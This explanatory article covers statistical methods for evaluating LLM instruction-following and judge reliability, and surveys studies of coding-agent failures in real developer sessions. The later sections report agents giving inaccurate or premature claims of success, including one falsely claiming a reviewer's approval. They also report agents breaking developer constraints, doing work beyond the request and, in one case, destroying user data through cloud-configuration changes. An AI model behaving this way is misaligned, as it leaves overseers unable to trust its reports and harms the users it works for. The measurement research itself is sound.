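The denominator, called Youden's J, also determines how much the correction magnifies other errors. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. DriftBench's judge of whole proposals has a J of 0.141, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes about seven points in the corrected rate.

That judge's specificity was estimated from 79 proposals, with two false alarms. With no false alarms, the corrected rate in the table would have been 30% instead of 17.5%, and with four it would have been zero. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for the small number of human labels. For DriftBench's figures, it runs from 0% to about 35%, even when the observed 5% is treated as exact. SEQUOR's validation used about 1,000 replies of each kind, so the corresponding uncertainty is only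 about two percentage points either way.

The interval covers chance variation in the sample, but the correction also depends on assumptions that a larger sample wouldn't fix:

- The labels are right. If the raters missed violations too, the corrected rate will be wrong by an unknown amount.
- The judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled replies as on the replies under test. The two sets may contain different shares of violations, but the violations in one can't be easier to spot than those in the other.
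- The judge does better than chance, so that J is above zero.

SEQUOR's validation gives only weak support for the second assumption, because its replies were written for the validation and included no earlier conversation. A corrected rate below 0% or above 100% can reveal a mismatch between the validation and the actual test. With SEQUOR's figures, any observed violation rate below 11.7% would give a negative corrected rate, which would suggest that the judge raises fewer false alarms in the actual test than it did on the prepared replies.

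When violations are rare, testers learn most by labelling more compliant replies than violations, because a small change in the false-alarm rate affects so many compliant replies. If the judge is as accurate as SEQUOR's and the observed violation rate is 20%, Lee and colleagues' rule gives a ratio of about twelve compliant replies to each violation.

It may be better to skip the judge and estimate the rate from human labels alone. In DriftBench, people found violations in 27.5% of the 109 proposals they rated. Treating the proposals as independent gives an interval of about 20% to 37%, much narrower than the one for the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues worked out when a fixed number of human labels is better used to calibrate a judge than to estimate the rate directly. If half the replies are correct and the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect ones, calibration is better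 only when the judge is right at least 85% of the time. This assumes plenty of labels and an almost unlimited supply of replies to judge. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, was accurate enough.

### Judges whose errors depend on the model

Comparing two chatbots requires the judge to be equally accurate on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that on multiple-choice biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler found that using the same error rates to correct both models' scores could put the wrong model ahead, with an interval that seemed to rule out the right answer. In a simulation with a weak judge, this shared correction was sometimes worse than no correction.

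To check whether one correction works for every chatbot, a tester can label some replies from each and compare the judge's J across them. If the values differ clearly, each chatbot needs its own correction. This labeling removes some of the saving from using a judge, but without it the tester can't know whether sharing labels across chatbots is safe.

Judges can also differ systematically in how they treat their own replies. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested twelve judges on tasks where a program could determine the right verdict. For requirements that a reply had failed, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own replies by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

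On IFEval's instructions, such as a ban on commas, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. The effect was much larger for code. When judges had to decide whether a program would pass a given test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing programs as those of unrelated models. Its overall accuracy was 97%, which again hid errors that matter when comparing models.

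SEQUOR uses GPT-oss-120B as its judge and also scores it as one of eleven models. The model's ratio on IFEval was 1.30 (95% interval 0.81 to 1.85), which is compatible with either no favouritism or a good deal of it. SEQUOR's scores for that model are therefore worth checking separately, although these results don't show that the scores are too high.

Pombal and colleagues also found that judges favoured other models from their own family (the same developer's series). *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports the same for medical answers. Judges ranked their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show how much judges favour other models in their family. Explicit scoring criteria barely changed judges' preference for their own answers, which was 1.22 places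 with the criteria and 1.26 without them.

A judge may prefer replies from its own model family because they really are better, rather than because it is biased. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses how earlier studies tried to separate the two explanations, which is difficult to do with DriftBench's scores. As a judge, Opus 4.6 scored Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from its own family, 0.81 points higher than GPT-5.4 did, a wider gap than for any other model. Opus may have scored a related model too generously, or GPT-5.4 may have scored a competitor too harshly. Settling this takes evidence beyond the scores, such as program checks or human labels, which don't depend on either judge.

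A panel of judges from different model families reduces self-preference. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, but some remained. A panel also can't correct an error that most of its members share.

Most of this research tests judges on single replies. *RankJudge* (2026) generates multi-turn conversations based on documents and inserts errors of known types, so a tester can count how many a judge finds. Inserted errors, like SEQUOR's prepared violations, may be easier to notice than natural ones. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on each constraint in a request separately. It also rewords the judge's instructions or changes the form of the reply in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict, then checks whether the verdict stays the same.

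### Why 10,000 replies can count as 926

Even with a perfect judge, testing a limited number of conversations leaves some uncertainty in the results. The usual formula for a margin of error treats every reply as independent evidence, but replies in one conversation share a user, a task and often a constraint, and a model may copy its own earlier mistake. Fifty failures in one conversation are therefore weaker evidence about a chatbot than one failure in each of fifty conversations.

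The within-conversation correlation, ρ, measures how alike these replies are. It is 0 if one reply's failure has no bearing on the others, and 1 if every reply in a conversation passes or every reply fails. With N replies in conversations of m turns each, the number of independent replies that would carry the same information is

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose a test has 200 conversations of 50 turns, and the correlation between replies in the same conversation is 0.2. The 10,000 replies then carry as much information as about 926 independent ones (10,000 ÷ 10.8). If 20% of replies contain a violation, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.8 points either way, but the correct margin is about 2.6 points. The usual formula could therefore make a two-point difference between chatbots look decisive when it may be due to chance.

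Making the conversations longer adds little precision. With a correlation of 0.2, 200 conversations give at most the precision of 1,000 independent replies, however many turns they have. Spreading the same 10,000 replies over 1,000 ten-turn conversations would raise the effective number to about 3,570. Short conversations can't measure drift at turn 50, though, so a tester who needs late turns has to run more long conversations.

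The size of the correction varies from one set of conversations to another. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) looked for measurements associated with signs of manipulation in 202 conversations between people and chatbots. Treating turns as independent produced 65 statistically significant associations, but 30 of them (46.2%) were no longer significant in a test that accounted for dependence between turns. The conversations came from only four users, one of whom supplied 79.1% of the data, so that percentage may not hold elsewhere. In three public collections of dialogue, the corresponding figures were 0%, 0% and 5.3%.

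Schessl also analysed counselling sessions, where resampling whole recordings instead of single utterances made the intervals 1.725 times as wide at the median, as if there were about a third as much data. In *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025), allowing for dependence widened the intervals by at least 10%. Testers therefore need to measure the effect in their own data.

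### Resampling whole conversations

The bootstrap, a way to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can account for this dependence without a separate estimate of ρ. For a test with 200 conversations, the tester:

1. draws 200 conversations at random from the test, allowing the same one to come up more than once;
2. keeps every turn of each conversation drawn and calculates the failure rate;
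3. repeats this several thousand times;
4. takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing individual replies would break up the conversations and make the interval too narrow. When two chatbots have had the same conversations, each draw should include both chatbots' replies, so that an unusually hard conversation affects both rates.

Sometimes a single conversation is still too small a unit to resample. SEQUOR uses each set of 50 questions in seven versions, so a tester who combines the versions should draw all seven together. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) does this with conversations that exist in ten languages, applying each draw to all ten. When comparing judges, Kruthof resamples research briefs because each brief appears in many runs.

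The same procedure can also account for the judge's errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled the 82 papers, drew new values for the model's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the limited number of human labels, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. Someone testing chatbots can do the same by resampling conversations instead of papers. The researchers acknowledge that they had no labels for pairs in which people had written both comments, so they had to assume that the model's error rates were the same for those pairs.

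A simpler alternative is to adjust the margin of error directly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for clustered standard errors, which adds a term for how much the scores of replies in the same group rise or fall together. Both methods need a reasonable number of conversations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against standard confidence intervals when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. That limit applies more naturally to the number of conversations than to the number of turns, so twenty conversations of 50 turns each would count as 20 data points, not 1,000.

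If each conversation ran only once, all these intervals describe how much the rate might vary with different conversations, not how much it might vary if the same ones ran again.

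## Measuring failures in real developer sessions

Logs of real sessions record what happens when people are doing their own work, but they don't list the instructions that applied at each point. Researchers mostly look for places where users object to what the chatbot did, then check the earlier conversation to find what went wrong.

### From a complaint to a recorded failure

The work has five steps. The tester:

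1. collects whole sessions, ideally including the commands the agent ran and the files it changed;
2. finds the messages that push back;
3. traces each one to the earlier instruction or fact that the reply went against;
4. discards cases that the log doesn't support;
5. labels what went wrong and, if the log shows it, why.

Testers need the whole session to trace a complaint to the instruction it refers to. "You did it again" at turn 8 may refer to an instruction from turn 3, and a tester who reads each message in isolation can't tell whether the reply broke that instruction or the user is asking for something new.

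Counting pushback would miss every failure in the ten-turn illustration, where five of the ten replies contain a fault but the user never mentions any of them. It might also produce a false positive at turn 6, where the user withdraws the rule requiring a one-line summary. The chatbot had done nothing wrong by writing summaries until then.

### Pushback in SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often developers pushed back against coding agents. The developers had installed Entire.io, a tool that records coding-agent sessions and links them to the developer's commits (code saved to the project's history). By September 2026 the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public code projects. Developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. These rates cover only Claude Code, Anthropic's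 command-line coding agent, which accounts for 68.8% of the sessions.

The April 2026 version reported lower figures, with pushback in 39% of turns and interruptions in 5%, for a total of 44%. Between the two versions, the number of sessions more than tripled, the number of projects rose from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85%. The falling share can't directly explain the difference, because both sets of rates cover only Claude Code. A sudden decline in the agents' quality is also unlikely, since the rates stayed fairly stable from January to September. The newly added projects and users probably differ from the first ones, although a change in how the researchers processed the logs could also explain the difference.

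The sample is still narrow. It has 589 users, who all chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project in which Entire.io develops its own tool. It includes no private company code. It probably also lacks some of the worst sessions, because a developer who abandons everything the agent wrote never commits the log.

A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, classified each message as pushback or not, based on the conversation up to that point. Baumann and colleagues compared its labels with those that two people had agreed on for 100 messages. The model's labels matched theirs 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback, and 67% of the time on which kind it was. Before discussing the messages, the two people had agreed on 85 of 90.

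An error rate of 21% means the true rate could be well above or below 45.7%. It would be about 25% if every error were a false alarm, and about 67% if every error were a missed complaint. If the model is equally accurate on messages with and without complaints, the usual correction for a judge's errors gives 43%.

### What a count of pushback gets wrong

Some pushback doesn't follow a failure. The instructions for SWE-chat's classifier count a change of requirements as a correction, with the example "on second thought, skip the tests". An agent that had written those tests as requested would have done nothing wrong. One failure can also produce several complaints. If a user complains after each of three failed attempts to fix a button, three turns contain pushback about the same fault.

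A narrower definition gives lower figures. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) labelled 74,998 messages that developers sent to assistants built into code editors. In 7.21% of messages, the developer redirected an assistant whose output ran but wasn't what they wanted, and in 24.00% they reported that something was broken. Together, these categories cover at most about 31% of messages. The tools and users differ from those in SWE-chat, so the definition explains only part of the gap. Reports of something broken also include faults the assistant didn't cause.

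Pushback also depends on the user. The most common type of user in SWE-chat keeps a stable goal and makes precise corrections, and may push back often even in a session that ends well. In the April version, a model judge gave 90% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100, even though 39% of turns contained pushback.

A complaint also requires the user to notice the fault. An invented package usually causes an error when the user tries to install it. But an invented explanation of why a library is slow, or a citation nobody opens, adds no error or complaint to the log. Tests built from conversations that users flagged miss these faults too. Pushback also depends on the type of work. In SWE-chat, it reached 74% in two of twenty topics, including the visual design of interfaces, where a user can easily see a fault.

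The last reply in a session can't receive pushback, because the user writes nothing after it. In a three-turn session, that is a third of the replies. If the code from the last reply fails an hour later, the user may complain in a new session, and a tester who studies each session separately will miss the connection.

Users also fix things without saying so in the chat. In the April version of SWE-chat, only 44.3% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a commit, and developers had deleted 42.2%. By September, the committed share had risen to 59.4%. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 cases the code didn't reappear in the commit in any form. The deletions show how much judgement users exercise outside the chat, but they aren't a count of errors, because developers delete code for many reasons, such as removing a temporary test.

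To estimate what pushback misses, a tester can check a random sample of the replies that received none, for example by running the code and looking up every name in it. The overall rate is then

faulty replies = (share with pushback × share of those with a real fault) + (share without pushback × share of those with a fault)

Suppose 45% of replies receive pushback and 60% of these contain a real fault. Of the other 55%, an estimated 10% are faulty, based on the sample. The overall fault rate is then 32.5% (0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.10). Counting every reply that received pushback would have given 45%, and counting only those where the pushback was justified would have given 27%.

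### How 29,896 candidates became 16,118 episodes

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted complaints and traced each one to its source. They combined 5,785 sessions from the April version of SWE-chat with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories in a project's files. The 20,574 sessions come from 1,639 projects and run from September 2024 to April 2026. About 12,200 took place in code editors such as Cursor, and the rest used command-line agents, mostly Claude Code.

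The researchers used GPT-5.4 to read each session as a whole and write a record of each breakdown in the collaboration, which they call an episode. Each record describes what the developer wanted, what the agent did and how the developer responded, and quotes the supporting messages. To fit long sessions into the model's input, the researchers cut the middle out of long agent replies but kept every user message in full. When they repeated the extraction on 30 sessions without cuts, the two sets of episodes overlapped by 81.8%.

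In one episode, a developer asked whether the agent could paginate a list. The agent made the list load more items as the user scrolled, and the developer asked, with some irritation, how to get to the next page. Nobody had specified page buttons, so the failure was recorded as the result of an underspecified request. A classifier that looked only for words like "wrong" or "undo" would have missed this failure.

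The first pass produced 29,896 records. Tang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again to check whether the quotations in each record supported its claim, and kept 16,118, or 53.9%. In most of the rejected records, the model had either applied its own standards, such as criticising an agent for not asking permission when the developer hadn't objected, or made a claim that depended on something outside the log. The most common reason for rejection, at 35.68%, was that the record claimed the agent hadn't carried out a task when the log might have omitted the file edits.

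This filter is deliberately strict. When the researchers removed the list of reasons for rejection from its instructions, it kept 74% of the records in their test instead of 56%, but 27 of the 30 newly accepted episodes they checked by hand were false positives. Because it is so strict, the filter may miss an agent's false claim to have edited a file when the log contains no edits for comparison.

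Two people then reviewed 200 of the accepted episodes and judged 93% to be genuine (95% interval 89% to 96%). They also rated how completely the method had found the valid episodes in 30 sessions, giving an average score of 1.77 out of 2. That score covers only failures that developers mentioned, so it doesn't measure how many went unnoticed.

GPT-5.4 also labelled each episode. The next table compares its labels on 100 episodes with the labels the two people agreed on after discussion. The middle column shows how often the two people agreed before the discussion.

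| Label | Agreement between the two people | Accuracy of GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the failure | 79% | 84% |
| Cause | 65% | 72% |
| Severity of the damage | 71% | 64% |

GPT-5.4 did the extraction, filtering and labelling, so a single blind spot could affect all three. As a check, Tang and colleagues ran the whole procedure on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8. It found 362 episodes, compared with GPT-5.4's 340, and the forms of failure were distributed similarly.

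Their definition gives a much lower failure rate than a count of pushback. Command-line sessions had 5.1 episodes per hundred turns. Most of those sessions came from the April version of SWE-chat, which reported pushback in 39 of every hundred turns, almost eight times the rate. Several complaints can belong to one episode, and a change of mind doesn't count as one. GPT-5.4 was also instructed to identify only failures that materially held the developer up.

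### What went wrong in the episodes

An episode can have more than one label, so the percentages in this table add up to more than 100%.

| Form of failure | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken developer constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread request | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Inaccurate report of the agent's own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
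| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Work beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

A broken constraint is close to an omission, though the label would also cover some cases of residue. In one mild case, a developer wanted a small database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration procedure. In a much worse case, a developer reported that an agent's changes to a cloud configuration had destroyed an application's user data, and then that the next set of changes would have deleted the user accounts again.

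Inaccurate reports are mostly premature claims of success. For example, one developer asked an agent to verify, item by item, that a feature was complete. The agent reported that all ten tasks were finished, and the developer replied with an error about a missing database column. In 27.56% of the episodes with an inaccurate report, the agent had also broken a constraint, often by reporting that it had met the developer's condition when it hadn't.

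The table has no category for invented details. An invented function would probably count as faulty code, and an invented command option as a malformed command. The table therefore can't show how often agents invent details, even among the failures that developers noticed.

Context loss was a cause in only 4.30% of episodes, but that figure may not reflect how often coding agents lose track of what the user has told them. The label covers any reply that conflicts with something established earlier, even if the agent could have restated it, so it doesn't distinguish forgetting from disregard. It also overlaps with a broader label for failing to follow a clear instruction, which accounts for 36.49% of episodes. If the user sets a rule in turn 2 and the agent breaks it in turn 20, either label could reasonably apply. In another 26.85% of episodes, the cause was unclear from the log.

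The sessions are also short, with a median of three user messages in editors and five on the command line, so there is little earlier conversation to forget. Only 72% of the cause labels are correct, so the measured share of a category this small could easily be several times too high or too low. The 4.30% figure is therefore weak evidence about forgetting in a fifty-turn session.

GPT-5.4 judged that 90.50% of the episodes led only to lost time and trust, 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and eleven episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. These severity labels were the least accurate of all the labels, and the two models disagreed mainly about whether an episode had only wasted time or had caused minor damage.

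Tang and colleagues found a visible resolution in 1,504 episodes, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed the problem only after the developer pushed back. They conclude that safety depends on developers supervising the agent. That may be right, but the percentage is partly a result of the method, because a mistake the agent repairs before anyone complains usually isn't counted as an episode.

### A larger share can mean a lower rate

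Broken constraints make up 49.49% of the failures on the command line and 32.26% in editors. It would be easy to conclude that command-line agents break constraints more often. But a share depends on how many other failures there are, and the command-line sessions had fewer failures per turn: 0.051, compared with 0.132 in editors. Multiplying the share by the rate reverses the order:

command line: 0.4949 × 0.051 ≈ 0.025 broken constraints per turn

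editor: 0.3226 × 0.132 ≈ 0.043 broken constraints per turn

This estimate is rough because Tang and colleagues don't specify how they averaged the failures per turn. If one session has one failure in two turns and another has one in fifty, dividing all the failures by all the turns gives 0.038, while averaging the two sessions' rates gives 0.26. The multiplication is valid only for the first kind of average, because the shares are also calculated from all the episodes pooled together.

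The published figures suggest it was the first kind. The percentages in the table imply that about 65% of the episodes came from editors, or 0.85 per editor session. At 0.132 failures per turn, an editor session would have to average about 6.5 turns. *Programming by Chat*, which drew on an earlier collection of SpecStory sessions, found an average of 6.48 user messages per session. The same calculation for the command line gives 0.68 episodes and about 13 turns per session, which is plausible because the median session has five messages but some are much longer.

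Counting by session reverses the order again.

| | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Broken constraints as a share of failures | 32% | 49% |
| Broken constraints per 100 turns | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Broken constraints per 100 sessions | 28 | 34 |

Command-line sessions have more broken constraints in total because they last longer. Which of the three rows to use depends on the purpose. Someone deciding how closely to check each reply needs the rate per turn, while someone planning a day's work may care more about the rate per session. The rate per turn doesn't compare equal amounts of work, because a command-line agent may run dozens of commands in one turn while an assistant in an editor changes a few lines. The two groups also use different agents for different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that moving an agent from an editor to the command line would change its behaviour.

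The same confusion can arise between studies. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate reports in 22.58% of failure episodes, which works out to about 18 inaccurate reports per 100 sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions. Severity probably explains much of the remaining gap, since Tang and colleagues count a premature "done", while the other study describes cases such as an agent falsely claiming a reviewer's approval.

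### Fewer failures, more of them broken constraints

Between February 2025 and April 2026, total failures per turn fell while the share of failures that were broken constraints rose. Agents could still have broken constraints less often over that period. For example, if an agent's failures fell from 20 to 10 per 100 turns while the share that were broken constraints rose from 30% to 45%, its broken constraints would fall from 6 to 4.5 per 100 turns. When total failures halve, that share has to double for the rate of broken constraints to stay the same.

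The fall in total failures may be partly due to a change in the sample. Tang and colleagues' trend line drops by 0.000264 failures per turn each day, or about 0.12 over the whole period. Command-line sessions, which have about 0.08 fewer failures per turn than editor sessions, became more common in the later months. A complete switch from editors to the command line would account for two-thirds of the fall, even if no agent had improved. The real switch was only partial, so on these figures the agents or their users probably did get better, but by less than the full 0.12 failures per turn.

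Tang and colleagues checked the shares separately for editor and command-line sessions. The share of broken constraints rose significantly in both, so the changing mix of sessions can't be the only reason. The share of inaccurate reports also rose overall, but the increase wasn't statistically significant in either setting alone. Some or all of it may come from the growing number of command-line sessions, where inaccurate reports make up a larger share of the failures.

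Broken constraints and faulty code occurred in the same session 0.71 times as often as they would by chance. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that following constraints and writing correct code are distinct aspects of an agent's behaviour. The ratio may exaggerate how separate they are if it leaves out sessions with neither failure. Suppose that out of 100 sessions, 20 have a broken constraint, 20 have faulty code and, because the two are unrelated, four have both. Dropping the sessions with neither failure leaves 36. Chance would now predict about 11 sessions with both, so the actual four would wrongly suggest that each failure is less likely when the other is present.

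Combining editors and the command line has a similar effect, because broken constraints are more common in one and faulty code is more common in the other. Given the shares in the table, combining them would alone lower the ratio to about 0.92.

Failures also cluster by project. After a session with at least one failure, the next session in the same project had a 51.9% chance of having one too, compared with 33.6% after a session with none. A tester who resamples to find the margin of error should therefore draw whole projects rather than individual sessions. This matters even more for a collection like SWE-chat, where one project supplies about a sixth of the sessions.

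### Checking code that nobody complained about

A program can inspect every reply in a log, including those that the user accepted without comment. In *Developer-LLM Conversations*, Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025) used linters, programs that look for errors in code without executing it, to check code in five programming languages. The code came from replies in CodeChat, a collection of 587,568 conversations between developers and ChatGPT models.

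Real conversations change subject, so turn 5 may have nothing to do with turn 1. In the topic with the longest conversations, the most common pattern was three changes of problem in a row. Zhong and colleagues therefore used a model that compares pieces of code to find runs of consecutive replies about the same program, and kept those that lasted at least five turns. For each turn, they calculated the share of these runs in which the code had a given kind of error. Because the same runs are counted at every turn, conversations that end early can't distort the trend.

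| Problem | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Statistically significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python: undefined variable | 23.5% | 32.8% | yes |
| Python: import error | 48.3% | 44.6% | yes |
| C++: missing system header | 37.9% | 46.5% | no |
| C++: syntax error | 4.2% | 8.1% | no |
| Java: missing required comment | 78.1% | 63.4% | yes |

An undefined variable is a name that code uses without giving it a value, which usually crashes the program. Zhong and colleagues see the increase in Python as a sign that the models had difficulty tracking variables across turns. They found no significant trend in JavaScript.

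The increase may come from false positives caused by linting each reply alone. If turn 5 contains only the function that the user wanted to change, the linter will report names defined in earlier replies as undefined, as in the load_orders example. The decline in import errors fits this explanation too, because a reply that shows only one function often leaves out the import lines.

The linter reports an import error whenever it can't find a package on the machine where it runs. The package may exist but not be installed there, so 48.3% is not a rate of invented packages.

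The conversations date from April 2023 to July 2025, and the models range from GPT-3.5 to o1, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. They are an even poorer guide to coding agents, which can read the whole project and run the code before replying. Long conversations were also rare. In CodeChat, 81% of conversations had a single turn, and only 3% reached ten turns.

CodeChat gives some idea of how many errors a search for complaints would miss. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 cases in which one reply contained a syntax error and the next did not. The user had pointed out the mistake and asked for a fix in only 23.0% of them. Other users asked a question that led towards the solution (17.0%), added specific instructions (16.4%) or requested the full code (11.0%). Some of those messages may have been indirect complaints, but in 3.1% of cases the user had moved on to a different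 task.
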